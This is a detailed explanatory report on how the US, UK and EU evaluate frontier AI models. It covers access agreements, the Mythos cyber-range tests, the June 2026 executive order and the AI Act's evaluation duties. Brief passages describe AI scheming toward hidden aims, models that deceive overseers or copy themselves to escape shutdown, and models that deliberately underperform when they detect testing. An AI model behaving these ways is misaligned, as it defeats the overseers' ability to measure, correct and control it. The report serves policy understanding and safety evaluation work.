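# Frontier AI model evaluation in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union: voluntary tests, legal duties and mutual recognition

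## Who evaluates frontier models, and what an evaluation is

Frontier model evaluation tests the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind that run chatbots and coding agents, in a structured way for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Developers test their own models, and since 2023 governments have tested them too. In the United States and the United Kingdom, government institutes test models by agreement with the developer, often before release. In the European Union, the AI Act (the Union's general law on artificial intelligence) requires developers to evaluate their most capable models, and the European Commission can demand access and run its own evaluations.

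The UK gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos months before the EU did. Anthropic, a developer in San Francisco, previewed the model in April 2026 and gave it only to a small group of vetted organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. The UK's AI Security Institute tested it almost at once and published an assessment, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The European Commission spent weeks asking for access without success, as The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported in May. Late that month Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They then negotiated for months over the type and scope of access, and a White House restriction on foreign access complicated the talks. ENISA finally received a later version, Mythos 5,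 in September. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which neither ENISA nor the UK institute had, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

The UK institute and its American counterpart rely on voluntary agreements and could not have demanded access to a model. ENISA has no power of its own to compel a developer to hand one over, but the Commission has had that power since 2 August 2026. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier had said beforehand that it would secure access to Mythos "if needed" once that date came, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. When access came five weeks after the date, he attributed it to "constructive engagement". Nobody outside the talks knows how much the new power influenced them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had it within about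 a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The UK institute had tested a Mythos model five months before ENISA did, which shows that an evaluator can get access without the legal power to demand it.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, as Mythos was in April 2026. The boundary is loose. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (from before February 2025), the UK's AI Security Institute describes choosing systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the amount of computing in training as a rough guide, and concedes that this could miss other risky systems. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that developers' own criteria still partly determine what "frontier" means. The AI Act has a more precise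 category, the general-purpose model with systemic risk, and presumes that a model belongs to it once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Because that threshold is fixed, a model can stay in the legal category long after better ones have overtaken it.

A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do despite its safeguards. A common format in cybersecurity is the "capture the flag" challenge. The evaluator hides a piece of text, the flag, in a target computer system and gives the model tools to try to break in. A program can score the test because the model either retrieves the flag or fails to. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) cites the UK institute's finding that Mythos Preview, the April version, succeeded on expert-level cyber tasks more than 70% of the time. This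 success rate applies to a particular set of tasks and does not measure the probability that a real attack on a defended network would work.

Other methods are slower. Evaluators put open-ended questions to a model and have a second model grade the answers against experts' marking schemes. In red teaming, specialists spend days probing the model. In "uplift" studies, evaluators compare people who work with the model against people who have only, say, an internet search. The UK institute arranges these methods in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are worrying, testers spend another week or two on manual work, and a large jump in capability can justify several weeks of full red teaming. The automated tests are broad but support only weak conclusions, and the institute warns against basing strong claims on them alone. It also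 thought the science too young for evaluations to certify that a system is safe. On that view, a government that accepted another's results would not be accepting a certificate of safety.

A pre-deployment test is an evaluation done before a model is released to the public. According to an opinion article from the think tank CEPA, the UK institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025 and found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that could have let users get help with biological weapons, all of which OpenAI had fixed by launch. Testing at this stage lets the developer make changes before release, but the work is rushed. The UK institute therefore designs its experiments, and drafts and approves the outline of its report, before the model arrives.

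Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance out of it. A model may fail a hacking problem typed into a plain chat window but solve it when given a command line, a program that feeds error messages back to it, and fifty attempts. Besides adding such tools, which evaluators call scaffolding, the UK institute rewrites prompts, adjusts settings, breaks safeguards and fine-tunes the model (trains it further for the task). If evaluators do too little of this, the score understates what a determined attacker could do. Tuning the tools on the same tasks that are later scored makes the score too high, so the institute uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring. It admitted that it was a long way from being able to claim that it elicits a model's best performance.

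A checkpoint is one saved version of a model. If a developer sends an institute a checkpoint three weeks before launch, continues training, and releases a later one, the institute has scored a version that the public never uses. The two versions may or may not behave almost identically. The UK institute has considered doing most of its testing on early "proxy" models, which would give it more time, but it said that how similar a proxy must be to the released model is an open question.

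### Testing the model and testing its safeguards

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, then add protections such as filters that block suspicious prompts and answers. If an evaluator asks the finished product how to culture a pathogen and it refuses, the evaluator learns that the safeguards worked on that request, but not whether the model could have answered without them.

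Capability tests therefore need the safeguards removed. The UK institute wants a "helpful only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse, and the means to switch off the remaining protections and fine-tune the model. These tests show what a malicious user could obtain if every protection failed, or what a thief could do with a stolen copy. Safeguard tests use the version the public will get, with all protections switched on, and measure how much skill and effort it takes to get past them. Tests of this kind found the dozen or so holes in GPT-5's safeguards.

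A model's capabilities don't determine how well its safeguards withstand attack, and safeguards that fail within minutes may matter little if the model is weak. If a developer replaces a filter without retraining the model, old capability results still stand, but old safeguard results may be worthless. Saying only that an agency "has tested" a model therefore conveys little. The Next Web pointed out that when ENISA began work on Mythos 5, neither the Commission nor Anthropic said which configuration ENISA had. Outsiders could not tell whether it was testing the model's capabilities or its safeguards.

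### The bodies that test

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute around the time of the AI safety summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It renamed the body the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, keeping the abbreviation AISI. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no statutory basis and cannot impose its conclusions on companies or other governments.

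The American body has had three names. The Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency within the Commerce Department. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) but stayed within NIST, as NIST (2025) told its staff. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asking who would check whether a model is safe and promising that "we're not going to regulate it". By mid-October 2026 the body was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, probably because President Trump had directed federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Most writing on the centre's tests still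 uses the older abbreviation, CAISI.

The US centre's legal basis is as weak as AISI's. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's, by the figures in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The same article reports that the centre had no permanent head in November and had stopped publishing its research. Its mandate also matters for mutual acceptance, because NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists, beside testing, the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments.

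The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission created the office by a decision of January 2024. It is part of the directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology and has no legal personality separate from the Commission. It began enforcement with a team of 36 people. For technical work on cyber risks, it has hired a consortium of the consulting firms Capgemini and Wavestone and France's national testing laboratory, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*.

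ENISA, a separate EU agency, dates from 2004 and has had a permanent mandate since the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019. Its interest in what models can do to computer systems extends beyond American models. It is also testing how well the French developer Mistral's models find, fix and exploit vulnerabilities, according to ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026).

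Private evaluators have no public authority and work with whatever access developers grant. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, grew out of the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center and specialises in testing what models can do autonomously. Apollo Research, a London start-up, tests models for deception and scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden aim.

### From Bletchley to enforcement

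- November 2023: governments meet at Bletchley Park, and the UK and the US each announce a safety institute.
- May 2024: leading developers sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises, at a second summit in Seoul.
- August 2024: the AI Act enters into force, with most of its duties still to come.
- November 2024: the institutes form an international network, with the EU among the founding members.
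- February and June 2025: the UK and then the US drop "safety" from their institutes' names.
- July and August 2025: independent experts complete the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, and the AI Act's duties for those models begin to apply, though the Commission cannot yet enforce them.
- June 2026: after the alarm over Mythos, the White House sets up a framework under which developers may, if they choose, give the government access before release.
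- 2 August 2026: the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin.

### Who tests, by what authority, for which risks

Jurisdictions can differ over who does the testing. In the United States and the United Kingdom, the institutes' staff run the tests. The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate their models, in addition to any evaluation by the Commission. American rules on outside evaluators also vary. California's law on frontier models requires developers only to disclose whether they used one, while Illinois requires them to use one, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules.

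They also differ in authority. Where testing is voluntary, the developer can refuse, or can negotiate the version, the dates and the depth of access. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and request corrective measures. The American government asks developers only for voluntary access, but it can also restrict access to their models through export controls. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export control directive that barred anyone without US citizenship from accessing Mythos and Fable, both Anthropic models. It later eased the restrictions, but for a time whether the EU could test an American model depended on an American export decision as well as on the developer's cooperation.

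The risks covered also differ, although everybody tests for cyberattacks and for help with biological or chemical weapons. CAISI concentrates on these "demonstrable risks", and separately examines foreign models for backdoors and malign influence. AISI's early programme also covered autonomous action and effects on society, such as whether a model can manipulate people's beliefs. EU rules extend to large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. CSIS found that the American state bills, by contrast, define catastrophe by high thresholds, typically more than 50 to 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. An excellent American report on a model's hacking ability could therefore save the AI Office some work on cyber risk, but the Office would still have to assess manipulation from scratch.

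## How the US and UK institutes test models by agreement

AISI in the UK and CAISI in the US test frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. Both institutes then follow much the same steps. They obtain the model, run tests that they have mostly prepared in advance, tell the developer what they found, and sometimes publish the results. AISI described its procedure in detail in an early account that mixes what it was doing then with what it hoped to do later. NIST's announcements about CAISI give only an outline.

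### The agreements

CAISI's first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, when Joe Biden was president. On 5 May 2026 the centre announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover testing before release, assessment after release and other research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The centre had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to match the commerce secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, but NIST did not say which terms had changed. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies the renegotiated agreements as those with OpenAI and Anthropic.

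NIST also did not specify a minimum testing period or explain whether a developer can withdraw partway through a test or who decides what to publish. It said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. That figure may include assessments made after release, so readers cannot tell from it how often CAISI tested models before release.

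The new agreements brought the number of large developers offering early access to five, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Meta, which also builds frontier models, was not among them.

AISI also depends on developers' consent. By the time it wrote its early account, it had published results on four models from major companies, carried out several pre-deployment tests, and begun joint testing with its American counterpart. It had also worked out a list of what it needed from a company, which is the best guide to what a good agreement contains.

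### Access, time and secrecy

Testers need more than the product released to the public. The AI Security Institute wants a version of the model that has not learned to refuse, as well as regular conversations with the company's staff before and during the test. It wants to talk to the people who have evaluated the model most, because they know which prompts and tools bring out its best performance. They can also describe the safeguards planned for release and share the company's test results, which help the institute judge its own work. If the company's engineers got the model to solve a task and the institute's testers can't, the fault probably lies in the testers' elicitation.

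NIST says American developers "frequently" give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, but it gave no count. Some of the 40 evaluations may therefore have used models that still refused dangerous requests.

Developers and testers both have secrets to protect. A developer that runs the model on its own servers could record all the testers' questions. If it later trained a model on them, the next round of scores would mean very little. AISI therefore seeks guarantees that the developer won't log its tests. It also keeps part of its method secret, and says it is still working out how much to tell companies so that they trust the results without learning the whole test.

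AISI holds unreleased products and notes on how to misuse them. Its testers may produce a more dangerous model than the one they received, for instance by fine-tuning it on hacking tasks. The institute pays for regular attempts to break into its systems. It divides its staff into groups, each with a list of named members, and lets each group see only what it needs. It gives every major company and every pre-deployment test a code name.

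CAISI can go further, because its agreements support testing in classified environments. Working out how a model might help with an attack often takes sensitive information about weapons or particular hostile groups, as AISI found in its own risk modelling, and government testers can use such information where private ones usually can't. CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, which brings together experts from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Its members give feedback on CAISI's tests, and evaluators from across government can take part in them. However, classification makes the results harder to share, especially with foreign governments.

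Time is the scarcest resource in a pre-deployment test. The developer sets the launch date, and AISI wants to finish testing, check its results and report back before then. A model that raises enough concern to need every tier of testing, from automated tests to full red teaming, can easily take over a month to test.

### Choosing the tests

AISI tries to design its tests around specific harms. Its staff first describe how an ability of the model could lead to damage, such as how writing code could lead to an attack on critical infrastructure. They then look for tasks that measure that ability. The tasks should fit the expected attacker. If the concern is an inexperienced criminal, the prompts should resemble what such a person would type, and the institute suggests taking them from recorded sessions with real novices.

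Some abilities, such as helping to make a weapon, are too dangerous to test directly. Testers instead use a stand-in, for example a harmless task that requires similar skills, and ask specialists whether success at it would be evidence of the dangerous ability. Covering enough skills is also difficult. AISI found that a model's scores can vary greatly from one kind of hacking to another, so a poor score in one is little evidence that the model is weak at the others.

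A raw score also needs a point of comparison. AISI regularly runs its tests on models that are already public, and has experts or novices, depending on the risk, attempt some of the tasks. The comparison can still mislead. If testers spend two weeks finding the right prompts for a new model but spent two days on the old one, part of the gap between the scores reflects the difference in effort.

Before the model arrives, AISI approves a plan that sets out the tasks, the scoring rules, the method for finding good prompts and the kinds of headline claim that the results could support. Testers choose the final prompts and settings later because they need the model to do so. Researchers in medicine and psychology call this kind of advance planning preregistration and use it to stop themselves from picking the most striking result afterwards. AISI says it does this for more practical reasons, to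 reduce work during the test and allow more time for review by its research directors and outside advisers.

AISI has specialists probe a model by hand in one of two ways. They can follow a script, asking for help with each known step of a particular crime, or give the model a broad aim, such as making a lot of money, and see how far it gets. Probing by hand reveals behaviour that a fixed set of questions would miss, but it is expensive. The testers usually run each scenario only once, so chance can affect the finding.

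One of CAISI's newer tests is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. The questions are realistic, and their answers could be used for good or bad purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran about 30 frontier models on them. The models answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best ones about 67%. They also answered most of the questions they had marked as possibly dual-use. Scale's researchers had expected the models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but the models did not.

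DualChem's questions are not public, so developers can't train on them. Like other automated tests, though, DualChem can't show how much further a novice would get with a model's help, which requires an uplift study.

Scoring only the final result can also hide mistakes. In the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on the evaluation of AI agents, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A test that checks only the booking will count it as a success, even if the agent made a serious mistake along the way. Kapoor adds that no standard process yet exists for testing how safely agents act. A program that scores a hacking challenge by looking for the flag can miss such mistakes too.

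### Mythos Preview on a simulated network

In AISI's best-known test, Mythos Preview had to attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. AISI built this "cyber range", a network for practising attacks, because capture-the-flag challenges test one skill at a time, while a real intruder has to string together dozens of steps across many machines. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the entire network. AISI estimates that this would take a person about 20 hours.

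The testers told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps over all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Counting steps is useful because it shows progress before any model completes the attack, and would distinguish Opus 4.6 from a far weaker model that also failed to finish.

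Performance was still climbing when the model reached the token limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens would probably do better. But the network was easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending it, it lacked security tools that companies often have, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had got it inside. AISI could not say how the model would do against a well-defended network.

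The institute was equally careful in interpreting a failure. Mythos Preview could not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on the technology that runs industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so the failure showed almost nothing about its skill with industrial systems.

In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer checkpoint of the same model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10, and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. Because these ranges overlap so much, the rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones is weak evidence by itself. Cooling Tower also suggests improvement, since the earlier version never finished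 it. Together, the results make a real improvement likely, but its size is very uncertain.

AISI concluded that a model can become noticeably more capable without a new release. It had described the April work as pre-deployment testing, but within weeks the results understated what a model of the same name could do. One test before launch is not enough if the developer keeps improving the product. In its earlier account, the institute had proposed testing when a model in training overtakes the best existing one, when a developer adds a tool such as web search, and when outsiders discover a new way to get better performance from a model. This would require more work from developers than a single testing period before release, and under a voluntary system they would have to agree to every round.

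OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the April version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports sceptics' observation that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that GPT-5.5's launch brought no catastrophe. This is a fair answer to the more alarming talk about Mythos, but it doesn't conflict with AISI's finding, which concerned undefended networks and an attacker who was already inside.

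AISI is also running out of hard tasks. It keeps a separate set of shorter hacking problems and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It uses these estimates to calculate the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from the 8 months it had estimated the previous November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. They solved nearly all the longest problems even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, which AISI keeps low so that it can compare models over time. Only six problems take a person eight hours or more, so the newest estimates are based on very little data. The institute is now building ranges with active defences.

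### After a bad result

AISI tries to tell the developer what it found before the model is released. When it finds a problem in the safeguards, it can report which attack got through or which harmful request the model complied with. The developer can then fix the problem and ask AISI to test again. AISI found vulnerabilities of this kind in GPT-5 before its launch, and OpenAI fixed them.

A worrying capability is harder to deal with. The skill that lets a model find a flaw and break in also lets it fix the flaw, so a developer can't simply remove the harmful use. It can add filters, sell the model only to selected customers, delay the release, or release it anyway. The company decides, because neither institute can block a release. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview on its own initiative, and AISI has not claimed that its test played a part in that decision.

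After the Mythos test, AISI published advice for potential targets of such a model. It told organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep proper logs, and it pointed them to Cyber Essentials, a scheme run by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. An evaluation can be useful in this way even if the developer ignores it, because it gives the government some time to prepare.

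AISI would like a firmer arrangement and has been working on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that should trigger an agreed action once a test shows that a model has reached them. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed that governments have a role in setting such thresholds. But AISI acknowledged that evaluators and companies still lacked a common standard for what a developer must do when its model reaches one. It was also still deciding how to tell a company about findings related to national security.

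In the United States, NIST says it hopes developers will respond to test findings with "voluntary product improvements". CAISI has no authority of its own over releases, so a developer that dislikes its findings can release the model anyway. The government has a stronger tool in export controls, which it used on Mythos, but that power comes from trade law.

Public criticism might still put pressure on a company if the public hears of the problem. AISI's reports on Mythos Preview give success rates, token budgets and the reasons for doubting them. CAISI, however, stopped publishing its reports, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why, according to the Associated Press. If CAISI finds something alarming now, the developer and part of the government may be the only ones who know.

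### The June 2026 order and the September accord

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after the alarm over Mythos. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' cybersecurity capabilities. The process includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify.

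The secretaries also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- choose those partners together with the government, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

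Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer shares the model with trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* instead describes them as coming before public release. Had the framework existed in April, the government could have had Mythos Preview before the vetted organisations did. Thirty days is a maximum and there is no minimum, so a developer that offers five days is still within the framework. The figure in an earlier plan was 90 days, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*.

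CAISI was already testing frontier models before release under the Trump administration, and it had announced three new agreements four weeks before the president's AI cybersecurity order. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) overlooks this when it calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with such testing. The order adds secret benchmarks, a central role for the NSA and a government say in who gets a powerful model first. It gives NIST only a consulting role, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) suggests that the framework may build on CAISI's existing evaluations. The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so testing whether models can help with biological or chemical weapons still depends on CAISI's own agreements.

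The order rules out using the framework to create a licence or any other mandatory clearance for new models. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) notes that binding rules would have to come from Congress. The order also attaches no consequence to a bad result, beyond the government's role in choosing early users.

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final. It did not release the document, the measures it would use or the date on which companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). By 10 September it had still not published the framework (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). There are good reasons to keep hacking benchmarks secret, but those reasons don't apply to how long the government gets with a model or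 which companies have signed up. Without those facts, outsiders can't judge whether the order changed much.

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI) signed a one-page accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors and an independent board committee to review the audits. The accord involves no government tests and has no formal means of enforcement, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) explains. At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

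### Is voluntary access enough?

Speed is the strongest argument for voluntary testing. AISI was five months ahead of ENISA on Mythos, though one case can't settle the matter, especially when American export controls interfered. An agreement between willing parties needs no legislation, and the parties can change it when the technology changes. NIST likewise says that CAISI's agreements leave room to respond quickly to new developments.

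Supporters can also argue that voluntary testing gives evaluators deeper access. A law can oblige a company to hand over a model and documents, but it is much harder to oblige engineers to be helpful, for example by mentioning a prompt that works surprisingly well or admitting that an internal test went badly. This is partly why AISI presents itself to developers as a constructive partner. The argument assumes that companies would be less forthcoming under a legal duty, which is still a guess. They might equally find it easier to cooperate if their competitors had to do so as well.

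Voluntary testing is weak because developers can refuse it, and those most likely to refuse may be the ones whose models most need testing. Mondaq's article argues that participation may become close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays away risks damage to its reputation and closer attention from national security officials. This is plausible for a large American company that wants to stay on good terms with the US government. But the pressure to take part has much less effect on how many days testers get or whether they receive the model without its safeguards.

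AISI concedes that short testing windows are a problem. Preparing tests in advance and working on earlier versions of a model both help, but the developer still decides how much time testers get. If the full sequence of tests takes over a month, even the longest window in Trump's framework may be too short for the most worrying models.

An evaluator that relies on developers' invitations has a reason to soften its criticism of them, which could compromise its independence. AISI says it has no conflicts of interest and chooses which risks to test. Its Mythos report was alarming, but it is limited evidence of independence because it confirmed what Anthropic had already announced, that the model was dangerously good at finding security flaws. A finding that embarrassed a developer just before a launch would be stronger evidence.

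Former officials told the Associated Press in November 2026 that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. By then the centre had lost two directors in a year, the first within days of being hired, and the head of NIST was filling in. Critics fear that the administration could alter or soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The Associated Press reported no case of anyone changing a result, but outsiders would have trouble noticing one because the reports are no longer public. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, objects to the secrecy itself and wants officials to explain such decisions in public.

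CAISI and AISI have a fair reason to keep their methods secret, since some of what they learn would help attackers, but they can still publish results. AISI has published success rates and the limits of its tests without giving instructions for an attack.

Some members of Congress want to make testing mandatory. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release and again after substantial changes, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days for its review, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* also reports Gottheimer's view that private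 evaluators cannot replace the government because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. The White House has resisted such requirements. When Trump signed his June order, the White House said that overseeing models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

The bill would address developers' refusal to have their models tested, and it would attach some consequences to a bad result. It would do less about the shortage of skilled testers. A developer could release its model if the government missed the testing deadline, so an understaffed agency would let through models it had not finished testing.

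## What EU law requires of developers

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers that offer a model with systemic risk in the EU to evaluate the model, even if no government tests it. They must also reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The article doesn't specify which tests to run, who should run them or how long they should take. The Code of Practice specifies most of this for the developers that have signed it.

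### The four duties in Article 55

*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The article doesn't name any protocols. The state of the art changes, so tests that were good enough in 2025 may not be good enough in 2027. AISI's short hacking problems are already losing their value in this way.

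Developers must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level", a phrase that refers to the scale of the risk, not the place of testing. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the Union market and can spread widely. The impact may come from the model's reach or from harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model that lets amateurs attack hospitals across Europe probably poses such a risk. Developers must act on the risks they measure, and the duty covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling and using it.

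The developer must report any serious incident and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", and in some cases to national authorities too. Finally, it must protect the model and the physical infrastructure that holds it. Otherwise, a thief could copy the model and remove the safeguards that the developer had tested.

### Which models, and from when

The 10^25 threshold creates a presumption that a developer can challenge. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it. The developer can argue in the notification that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model reached the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities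 or impact match those of the most advanced models.

The rules apply to foreign companies that make a model available in the Union, whether through a download, a cloud service or an app. Developers that release their models openly are exempt from some of the Act's other rules, unless the model has systemic risk. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model normally takes on no duties as a provider unless it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. That threshold comes from the Commission's guidelines, which are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

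The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them with fines. Developers of models on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Assuming that both have systemic risk, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, gets the extra time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, does not. The extra time has limited effect because developers replace their leading models every few months, and few people will still be using the older ones by the deadline.

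### From risk to release decision

The Code's chapter on safety and security turns Article 55 into a procedure. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out ten commitments, which require a developer to do the following before release:

1. Write a framework that explains how it will measure risks and which levels of risk it will accept. It must settle the framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.
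2. Identify the model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory, and the developer must look for others.
3. Analyse each risk by evaluating the model, working out how harm could come about, and estimating how likely and how severe it would be.
4. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors such as poor elicitation.
5. If they are not acceptable, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

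The four compulsory risks are:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack with such weapons, or makes the attack much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model, perhaps because it deceives them or copies itself.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
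- **Harmful manipulation:** the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

A signatory must not release a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. This is a firmer consequence than any in the American or British arrangements. But the developer also decides what counts as unacceptable. It must define measurable levels of capability for each of the four risks, including at least one that the model has not reached, and justify them to the AI Office. Two companies could still find the same hacking ability in their models and make opposite decisions about release while following their own rules. The Code therefore relies heavily on the AI Office to read the frameworks critically and object to weak ones.

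### What counts as a rigorous evaluation

The Code requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts. The first, internal validity, means that the result is accurate within the test. The developer might show this with a large enough sample, repeated runs, and checks that the model didn't see the answers in training. A large enough sample can be hard to get, as AISI's ten attempts at The Last Ones show.

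External validity means the result is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A developer can support a claim of external validity by documenting how the test differs from the real world, as AISI did for its simulated network. Reproducibility means other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. Secret tests are harder to reproduce, but developers can send the materials securely to the AI Office instead of publishing them.

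When eliciting a model's capabilities, the developer must at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and test it with tools similar to those that customers will use. The developer must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms because it detects that it is being tested. If the decision to release the model depends on a safeguard, the developer must attack that safeguard, for instance by fine-tuning the model to ignore it.

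The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also requires open-ended testing, because a fixed list of tasks reveals only the problems that its designers thought of. But the chapter doesn't prescribe particular tests or pass marks. The methods can therefore improve without a new law, but it is harder to prove that an evaluation was too weak.

### What the AI Office receives

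The Model Report is the main way for the AI Office to learn what a developer found. It has to include:

- the reasons why the developer considers the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
- all evaluation results that bear on systemic risk, with the methods of testing, scoring and elicitation;
- at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
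- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's capabilities fully drawn out;
- any available reports by outside evaluators.

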